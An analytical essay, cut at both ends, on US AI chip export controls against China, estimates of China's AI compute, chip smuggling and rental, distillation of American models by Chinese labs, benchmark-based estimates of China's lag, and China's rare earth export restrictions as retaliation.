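In September 2022, weeks before the first rule, US national security adviser Jake Sullivan said that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. He was openly abandoning an older policy of staying a couple of generations ahead. Some analysts therefore see the controls as economic prevention, an attempt to stop a shift in power by economic means instead of force. Paul Triolo, for example, describes a policy driven by fear that China will reach AGI first. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) finds similarly broad aims in American policy, which it says assumes, among other things, that the controls will widen the lead in AI hardware and confine Chinese AI companies to their home market.

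On the narrower reading, the controls are meant to keep chips from China's armed forces. When BIS issued the first rule, its head, Alan Estevez, said he wanted to keep "sensitive technologies with military applications" from China's military, intelligence and security services. Sullivan later denied that the United States was imposing a technology blockade. The same chip can train a chatbot or analyse satellite images for an army, so a government that cared only about military uses might still restrict civilian buyers.

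The narrower aim of keeping advanced chips from the Chinese military is hard to reconcile with the evidence on smuggling. An army could probably run many useful systems on a few thousand chips, and smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands into China. If this was Washington's only aim, it has very likely failed. It has a better chance of limiting the total size of China's AI industry, which is what economic prevention requires. The November 2026 rule also applies to any company headquartered in China, whether or not it has military ties.

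But the H200 sales don't fit economic prevention well either. Kessler argued that selling the chip under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". If the US government had been convinced that each chip brought China closer to decisive power, it would hardly have allowed the sales in return for a 25% share. When BIS (2026) announced the new rule in November, it again emphasized security and said existing restrictions must not be "circumvented through remote computing arrangements". American policy has combined several aims, and their relative importance has changed from year to year.

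### How much compute China has

Researchers compare chips in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. This measure understates the usefulness of the H20, whose strength is memory, and probably overstates that of Huawei's chips, because their software is worse than Nvidia's.

ChinaTalk counted legal purchases and Chinese-made chips mainly from company reports and Epoch AI's sales data. It estimated smuggled and rented chips by running simulations that repeatedly drew each unknown quantity from a plausible range.

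| Source of compute, April 2026 | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Another ChinaTalk writer instead estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and reached nearly the same total. A speech on a Chinese government website, which a reader of the article pointed out, provides a rough official check. It put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk places inside China, but half as many if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic.

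Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 14%, largely because researchers count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives just over 5% at the end of 2025, counting only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and excluding smuggled and rented ones. ChinaTalk's figures for legal purchases and Huawei chips come to a similar share, about 6%, and its full total, which includes rented chips, is about 14%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where chips ended up, and finds that since 2022 about 10% of AI compute has gone to China, including China's own chips, and 72% to the United States.

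A later estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is higher than ChinaTalk's, probably in part because it uses a different method. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian account of a South China Morning Post report, gives the institute's figures as 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027. The 2026 figure is only a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in that year alone.

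### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips, and SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, makes a growing share of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the gap in total computing power is larger, at 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. By this measure, Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% using the high end of Epoch's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia.

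Epoch AI reached the 1.5 million by estimating how much memory Huawei could get.

| Memory available to Huawei in 2026 | Chips it supports |
|---|---|
| Slower memory instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from stockpiles or earlier smuggling | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out this year. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) had already identified HBM as the bottleneck in September 2025. The shortage has also changed what Huawei builds. The 950PR, its most common 2026 chip, has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C. Huawei would probably not have made that choice if it could buy HBM freely, so this is unusually direct evidence that the memory controls work.

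Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. But it also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Eleven times nine is 99, so if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would still be about 1% of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China produced for it, its output would reach about 11%.

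SMIC also produces many defective chips. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, an opinion article by Heffernan, cites a September 2026 CNAS estimate of 26% for the yield (the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work) of SMIC's 7-nanometre process, compared with 90% at TSMC. At those yields, SMIC would have to make about three and a half times as many chips as TSMC to get the same number of working ones.

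Yield falls steeply as chips get larger. In the simplest model,

yield = e^(−DA),

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the chip's area. Huawei cut the main pieces of silicon in its AI chips from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres, probably for this reason. If the 26% applied to the smaller size, only about 11% of the larger pieces would work.

SMIC is still improving. The research firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and found the most advanced chip yet made in China (Bloomberg Government, *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds*, 2025). But Epoch AI expects the lithography controls to keep SMIC's chips at about half the transistor density of TSMC's until 2030.

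### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's compute, not counting rented chips. Epoch AI combined two approaches. One starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say went missing, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each might sell.

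The largest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that known cases were probably about a quarter of the total, drawing on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. A single new case can change an estimate substantially, as when ChinaTalk raised its 2025 figure from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors described one alleged scheme. The similar results of different researchers are weak evidence of accuracy, because both Epoch AI and ChinaTalk built on a 2024 CNAS model.

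Trade records provide more independent evidence about smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, though customs records often disagree for innocent reasons. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* concluded in 2025 that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine the controls significantly.

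Until November 2026, a Chinese company could also rent chips it was not allowed to buy. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described five- to seven-year contracts for data centres in Southeast Asia and noted that they were legal under American law. BIS had considered renting out compute a service, and so outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

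The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more compute than about 760 H100s provide. Existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of the compute in clusters large enough for frontier training. Most of the rented capacity that outsiders can track is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia, which should make renting easier to police than smuggling.

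Whether the rule works will depend largely on BIS. The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos, and the company that runs the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from what is probably ByteDance. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. The newsletter reports that a week after the rule came out, President Trump got Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang, the company's best-known advocate of selling to China, as chief executive. The rule doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States.

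### What Chinese developers say about shortages

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. His more recent leaked remarks about how few chips Huawei could supply suggest the problem remains. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model says the model has less knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because DeepSeek used less compute to train it. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute and left little for research.

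Some companies have complained of chip shortages, but Tencent told investors in May 2025 that it had enough chips to train several more generations of models. Executives have reasons to reassure investors, or to blame a shortage for a disappointing model, so what companies try to buy may be better evidence than what they say. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia. Measured in H100-equivalents, that is more than Huawei's entire output for 2026. BIS returned the applications without a decision.

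### The cost to American companies

The controls have closed much of the large Chinese market to Nvidia. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion of H20s before the 2025 ban, according to Epoch AI, and in May 2026 Huang said the company had largely conceded China. The bank Jefferies forecast that the rental rule alone could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). Kress said the rule would not affect total revenue because Nvidia has a backlog of orders from other customers.

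They could both be right. While demand exceeds what Nvidia can make, it can sell the chips barred from China to other customers, so the ban reduces its revenue only a little. If the AI boom slowed, the loss of Chinese customers would reduce Nvidia's revenue much more, and by then some of them would have built their software around Huawei's chips.

### Whether the controls build up their own competition

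Critics, including Huang, argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China, mainly because tighter controls had paused Nvidia's official sales. Chinese regulators have also reportedly told new state-funded data-centre projects to use only domestic chips. Huawei now plans to release its next training chip in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

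The Institute for Progress answers that Huawei's main problem is making enough chips, not finding customers. Limits on chipmaking equipment hold down its production, and American chip sales would not change that. The institute also thinks Beijing would restrict American chips anyway to keep a market for Huawei. The H200s in Hong Kong support this second point, because Beijing kept foreign chips out even when Washington was willing to sell them. Whether Beijing would have done so without years of American controls depends on how Chinese leaders read those controls. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire also argues for keeping the controls, on the grounds that Huawei can't catch Nvidia.

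Selling Nvidia chips to China might take customers from Huawei, but selling chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory would help Huawei make more chips. One can therefore accept the critics' argument against controls on finished chips and still support the controls on tools and memory, which have the strongest evidence of an effect.

There is some evidence that China lags most at the largest scale. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest in China, to estimate its power supply, and from that how many chips it could hold. The estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000, or about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 therefore has about 14 times Horinger's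 capacity, while Epoch AI's customs data imply that the United States as a whole has about seven times as much AI compute as China. But one site is weak evidence, and until November Chinese developers could rent large clusters abroad.

### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Nobody can observe what China would have built without the controls. Its chipmakers were already behind in 2022, and Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, which would deter developers even if the chips were plentiful. Companies also stockpiled chips before new rules took effect, so purchases in any one year don't reliably show the rules' effect.

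Differences in spending could also explain the gap in AI compute. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites projections that the largest American cloud companies will make about $764 billion of capital investments in 2026, compared with $102 billion for their main Chinese counterparts. The Chinese companies' share of the combined total is about 12%, roughly the same as China's share of the two countries' combined AI compute by Epoch AI's customs estimate. Spending alone could therefore account for the whole gap, even if the controls had no effect.

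That conclusion would be premature, because the spending figures cover one year and include buildings and power equipment, while the compute has built up since 2022. More importantly, the controls may be one reason Chinese companies spend so little, since they can't buy the banned chips. Still, the comparison shows that China's share by itself proves little.

Black-market prices are better evidence of the controls' effect. According to Epoch AI, black-market buyers in China may pay one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which they would be unlikely to do if they could buy the same chips legally. By the earlier arithmetic, a control that doubled a rival's costs would delay the rival by less than six months. This estimate is rough because the premium applies only to smuggled chips, not to the much larger number that Chinese companies might have bought openly.

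The US government may not know how large its lead in compute is. ChinaTalk hopes that Washington has a better secret estimate, but ChinaTalk's own range for China's total compute is 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. If the United States had 72% of the 20 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide, its advantage could be anywhere from threefold to eightfold. An official who believed it was threefold might conclude that the controls had failed and ask for stronger action, while one who believed it was eightfold could be content to wait.

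## How fast following and distillation keep a lagging state in the race

If the United States has three to eight times as much AI compute as China, the earlier formula puts China about five to nine months behind, assuming that compute grows fivefold and methods become three times as efficient each year. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. But the formula also assumes that Chinese developers benefit from each new method as soon as American developers do, although American companies discovered many of the most important ones. Chinese developers can keep up this way only if they can learn from the leader with little effort.

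### Why the second to arrive pays less

A company at the frontier doesn't know which of its ideas will work, so it uses most of its compute for experiments, many of which fail. Once it releases a model with a new ability, its competitors know that the ability is possible and can concentrate on reproducing it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after Roger Bannister first did.

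Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, spread this way. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in late 2024. Several other developers followed within months, including DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. In biology, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

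Followers also learn from published papers and researchers' gossip, and they can hire people who already know what worked. Hiring probably helps China less than papers and gossip do, because American companies pay much better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

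A follower can save still more by starting from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and adapt. But the best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, so Chinese developers who use them are mostly building on each other's work. American developers can study these models too.

Following still takes time and money. Even a follower that knew exactly how a new model worked might need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they can't just copy other developers' methods. Epoch AI doubts that borrowed methods alone could make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

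### How distillation works

Distillation lets a follower copy some of what a stronger model can do without knowing how its developer built it. The follower collects many questions and tasks, for example in mathematics or programming. It gives them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and records the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. It then throws out the bad answers, which is easiest when a computer can check the result, and trains its own model, called the student, to give the answers that remain.

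A language model writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Training changes the student's weights to make the following sum as small as possible over all the teacher's answers:

−Σ ln p(teacher's next token, given the question and the answer so far).

If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 10%, that token adds 2.3 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 90%, the token adds only 0.1. After enough examples, the student tends to approach new problems as the teacher would, even though the student's developer has never seen the teacher's weights.

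The teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and is trained to produce more attempts like those that score well. A strong teacher can invent the tasks or grade the attempts.

Developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions, such as OpenAI's "mini" models. People who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred the full model only about 56% of the time.

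### What distillation transfers well and badly

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's smaller open-weight Qwen models by training them on R1's answers. Epoch AI reports the distilled models' scores on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition; MATH, an easier set of mathematics problems; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model's active parameters are the weights it uses for each token.

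| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The student with 7 billion parameters nearly matched R1 on MATH but scored about 30% lower than R1 on each of the harder tests. The smallest student scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA, which has four possible answers per question.

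Distillation works best for a narrow skill with plenty of checkable examples. It is worse at passing on broad factual knowledge, and a distilled model may do well on familiar tests but poorly on other tasks. Distillation also can't fully replace reinforcement learning, so the follower still needs its own chips and practice tasks. A follower can catch up with a developer by copying its model's answers, but would need new ideas or more compute to overtake it.

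Epoch AI tentatively thinks distillation could let a developer reach a broad level of ability with several times less compute. If distillation cut the compute needed by two thirds, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute could do what would otherwise take three tenths, and its lag would fall from ten months to about five.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most recent estimates put the lag between four and eight months. Several compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. This is close to comparing China with the United States, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

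Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three between 2023 and October 2025. This test is lenient because the open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in just 5% of simulations that account for uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was eight points on the index (90% interval seven to 11), or about seven months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

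The July 2026 findings of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, cover only hacking. AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier. AISI also asked the models to break into simulated company networks without help. In the main simulation, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as an American model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

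AISI used only a few simulated networks, none with human defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the Chinese models, so it may have slightly underrated them. It warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two American models from April that showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs a broader set of tests. In April, it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts that model, released in June, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, contains the two most recent measurements.

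| Measurement (2026) | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| CAISI, July | General | About 6 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These tests differ too much to show a trend across rows. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the two months before late August as a breakout period for open models, because the newest ones could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

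The lag may now be growing. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, an article on the technology news site Tom's Hardware, forecast a lag of up to nine months, compared with an estimate of three to six months in September. Nobody has measured a nine-month lag. The article attributes the increase to the new limits on renting chips, which have reportedly delayed Zhipu's releases, and to stronger American defences against distillation. Because the two came within weeks of each other, it will be hard to tell which had more effect.

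### Why the real gap may be larger

Developers can prepare their models for a public benchmark, but not for one whose questions they have never seen. CAISI tested the same models on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public programming benchmark, and on PortBench, its own unpublished benchmark, in which a model rewrites a program in another language.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (unpublished) |
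|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about six points on the public benchmark and 36 on the unpublished one. The gaps may differ partly because the benchmarks test different skills. But Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, and CAISI found the model significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

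Easy tests can also hide a gap, because scores near the maximum leave little room for a better model to score higher. In CAISI's three mathematics tests, every model scored at least 95%, and GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.8 on two of them.

A lag in months also measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, matching an American model 3.4 months older. By then the best American model scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag does not show how long the follower will take to reach that score.

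Impressions of the gap between American and Chinese AI can change much faster than the gap itself. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the release upset the comfortable American view that China was six to 12 months behind. About a week later, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a joint British and American cyberattack test, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

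### The accusations of copying

R1 shook stock markets in January 2025 because DeepSeek seemed to have nearly matched OpenAI's best models for very little money. DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3, the model behind R1, at about $5.6 million, though this covered only the final training run, not the earlier research. Within days OpenAI told reporters it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but did not publish that evidence. DeepSeek later said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data included many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly.

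In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of conducting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records of the requests, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

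Epoch AI thinks that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, and that a developer can distil R1 with about 4 billion. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, it would have collected only about 1.2 billion tokens. The activity Anthropic found therefore seems too small to explain much of DeepSeek's success, though DeepSeek may have taken more from other American companies, or from Claude without Anthropic noticing.

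In September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI took up the accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. They alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies believed that the Chinese government was probably aware of this, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered the extraction.

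*Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the agencies also disputed DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure because it left out the true cost of the distilled data. The agencies advised American companies to check customers' identities more carefully and to give suspected distillers less useful answers. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

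Large-scale distillation very probably took place, since the counts are specific and both a company and three government agencies have made similar claims. But outsiders can't check the records, and the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' data. The legal and moral line is also unclear. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method in general, and Fortune (2026) points out that the alleged abuse is hard to separate from standard industry practice.

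Nobody has shown how much the Chinese models gained from training on American models' answers. To find out, a developer would have to train the same model with and without those answers. MiniMax made almost four fifths of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, but Moonshot, which made about a quarter as many, later released Kimi K3. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the question, argues that the Chinese laboratories' progress depends in significant part on American models and that this strengthens the case for chip controls.

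### Whether a follower a few months behind has reason to attack

A country that can match each American advance within about six months has little to gain from a war over any one of them. Mueller points out that an attack would also destroy the work the country hopes to copy. Distillation discourages an attack more than theft does, because the country needs the American service to keep running and would probably lose access to it on the first day of a war, whereas it would keep any files it had already stolen.

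But American companies can remove this reason for restraint without a war. If they block distillation completely, China has less to lose by fighting and more reason to expect that it will fall behind. In Copeland's terms, the defences against distillation work like an embargo, though a mild one, because China would still have published methods, open-weight models and its own researchers.

A follower also can't distil a model it can't use. Suppose Chinese developers need six months to match an American model after its release, and the American company has already used the model internally for four months. The real lag is ten months, though the follower may not know it. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes keep back their most capable models, so its index may understate the gap. Competition discourages companies from withholding models, because a company that does so gives up revenue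 and may lose customers to a competitor that releases a similar model. A secret government project would have no such reason to release anything, so it could make fast following much harder.

The lag could also compound. Epoch AI expects companies with more compute to run more AI systems on their own research, which may widen the gap over the next few years. Suppose both countries gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index and the follower is eight points, or about seven months, behind. If AI then doubles the leader's speed but not the follower's, the gap after a year is 22 points. The reported lag would be only about nine months, because that is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. But at its own speed, the follower would need 19 months to reach the leader's present level. A government that watched only the reported lag could feel safe for too long, and then have little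 time to choose a response other than force. The follower would do better if it could keep copying, because a faster leader also produces more to copy.

If the first country to build AGI gained a lasting advantage, arriving a few months later would not help. CSIS describes a belief among strategic planners that the winner would begin a "hundred-year dynasty". A Chinese leader who shared this belief would not be much reassured by having matched every earlier model within six months. Fast following is therefore a good reason not to attack over an ordinary new model, but a poor one if leaders expect the next model to decide the race.

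Copying may also fail to reassure the leader. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind over the past year, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up or even winning. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. If no lead is large enough, each Chinese model that comes close will strengthen the case for tighter controls, even if its developers are only keeping pace.

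## China's rare earth controls as retaliation

Copying American models helps China keep up, but it does not make the chip controls more damaging to the United States. China has tried to do that by withholding minerals that American factories need. In 2025 the two governments came close to cutting off much of each other's high-technology trade before they agreed to a truce.

### Why a small trade gives so much leverage

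Rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. They exist in most parts of the world, but usually in low concentrations. Their most important use is in permanent magnets. A magnet made of neodymium, iron and boron is much stronger than an ordinary one of the same size, and adding a little dysprosium or terbium keeps it strong when it gets hot. Manufacturers use these magnets in electric cars, wind turbines, smartphones, medical equipment and missiles.

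China dominates every stage of rare earth production. It mines about 69% of the world's rare earths and makes 94% of permanent magnets, according to Antena 3's *China produce 94% din magneții permanenți ai lumii*, a Romanian account of a BBC report. It also does over 90% of the refining, according to *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), from the newsletter Global Rift. The United States imported only about $170 million worth of rare earth metals and compounds in 2024, but a carmaker can't finish a car without its magnets, so a missing part worth a few dollars can stop a production line.

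Refining is harder to replace than mining because the metals are so difficult to separate. Refiners dissolve the ore in acid and mix it with a solvent that takes up slightly more of one metal than of its neighbour, then repeat the step many times. If each step multiplies the ratio of two metals by 1.5, going from equal parts to 99.9% purity takes

ln 999 / ln 1.5 ≈ 17 steps.

This process purifies one metal from a single pair under ideal conditions. Ore contains a dozen or more rare earths, so a real plant needs hundreds of tanks and engineers with long experience keeping them in balance. The process also leaves acidic and sometimes radioactive waste. Until April 2025, even the main American mine, Mountain Pass in California, sent much of its output to China for refining.

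### From Japan in 2010 to the ban of 2024

In September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard ships near islands that Japan controls and China claims, and Japan detained the trawler's captain. About two weeks later, traders reported that Chinese customs officers had stopped rare earth shipments to Japan. Japan released the captain on 24 September. The Chinese government denied ordering an embargo.

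People often cite China's reported 2010 embargo on rare earth exports to Japan as the first proof that rare earth controls can coerce another country, but the evidence is thin. Amy King and Shiro Armstrong later examined Japanese trade records and found no uniform fall in imports. China had also cut its export quota for all customers by about 40% that July. It had put other pressure on Japan too, including detaining four employees of a Japanese construction company, so nobody can say how much the rare earth restrictions influenced Japan.

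The longer-term result is clearer. A decade after the dispute, Japan still bought about 60% of its rare earths from China, down from about 90%. Prices of some rare earths had risen roughly tenfold by mid-2011, which led manufacturers to use less of them and investors to open new mines. Japan's government and the trading company Sojitz financed Lynas, an Australian producer. The political scientist Eugene Gholz argued in 2014 that these reactions had already removed much of China's leverage. But prices had collapsed by then, and the main American producer, Molycorp, went bankrupt in 2015.

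China first responded to the chip controls by restricting exports of minerals other than rare earths. In July 2023, nine months after the first American rule, it announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in some chips and in infrared equipment. China makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). China later required similar licences for graphite and antimony.

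On 3 December 2024, a day after the Biden administration restricted high-bandwidth memory, China in principle banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. It also banned all exports to the American military of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In the announcement, reprinted by Guangxi News (2026), China threatened anyone in any country who passed the Chinese materials on to Americans. Reuters nevertheless found unusually large amounts of antimony reaching the United States through Thailand and Mexico in the following months, much as banned chips reach China through Malaysia.

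The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete ban on gallium and germanium would reduce American output by about $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01 percent, so the ban was more a warning than serious pressure.

### The escalation of 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world. Two days later China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and the magnets that contain them. The rule covered sales to every country, and China was slow to issue licences. In May China exported about 1,200 tonnes of magnets, 74% less than a year earlier, and 46 tonnes of that went to the United States. Ford had to close the Chicago factory that makes its Explorer, and its chief executive described the supply as hand to mouth. Suzuki stopped making one of its cars in Japan, and several European production lines shut down.

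By then the United States had raised its tariffs on China to 145%, and China had raised its tariffs on the United States to 125%. In mid-May the two countries agreed in Geneva to lower them, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the Geneva deal (2025) said that China would "eliminate retaliation". But China kept its licence requirements, and magnets still arrived slowly. The United States responded by stopping sales of chip design software, jet engine parts and other products to China. In June China promised to approve licences faster, and the United States lifted these restrictions within weeks. In July it also allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 chip to China again. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked that decision to the deal on magnets, although Nvidia had also lobbied hard for it.

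The next round began on 30 September, when BIS published its affiliates rule. Previously, a blacklisted Chinese company could buy American technology through a subsidiary that was not blacklisted. The new rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by blacklisted firms. The rule combined their holdings, so two blacklisted firms with stakes of 30% and 20% would trigger the restrictions, as the National Law Review explains in *BIS's 50% Rule*.

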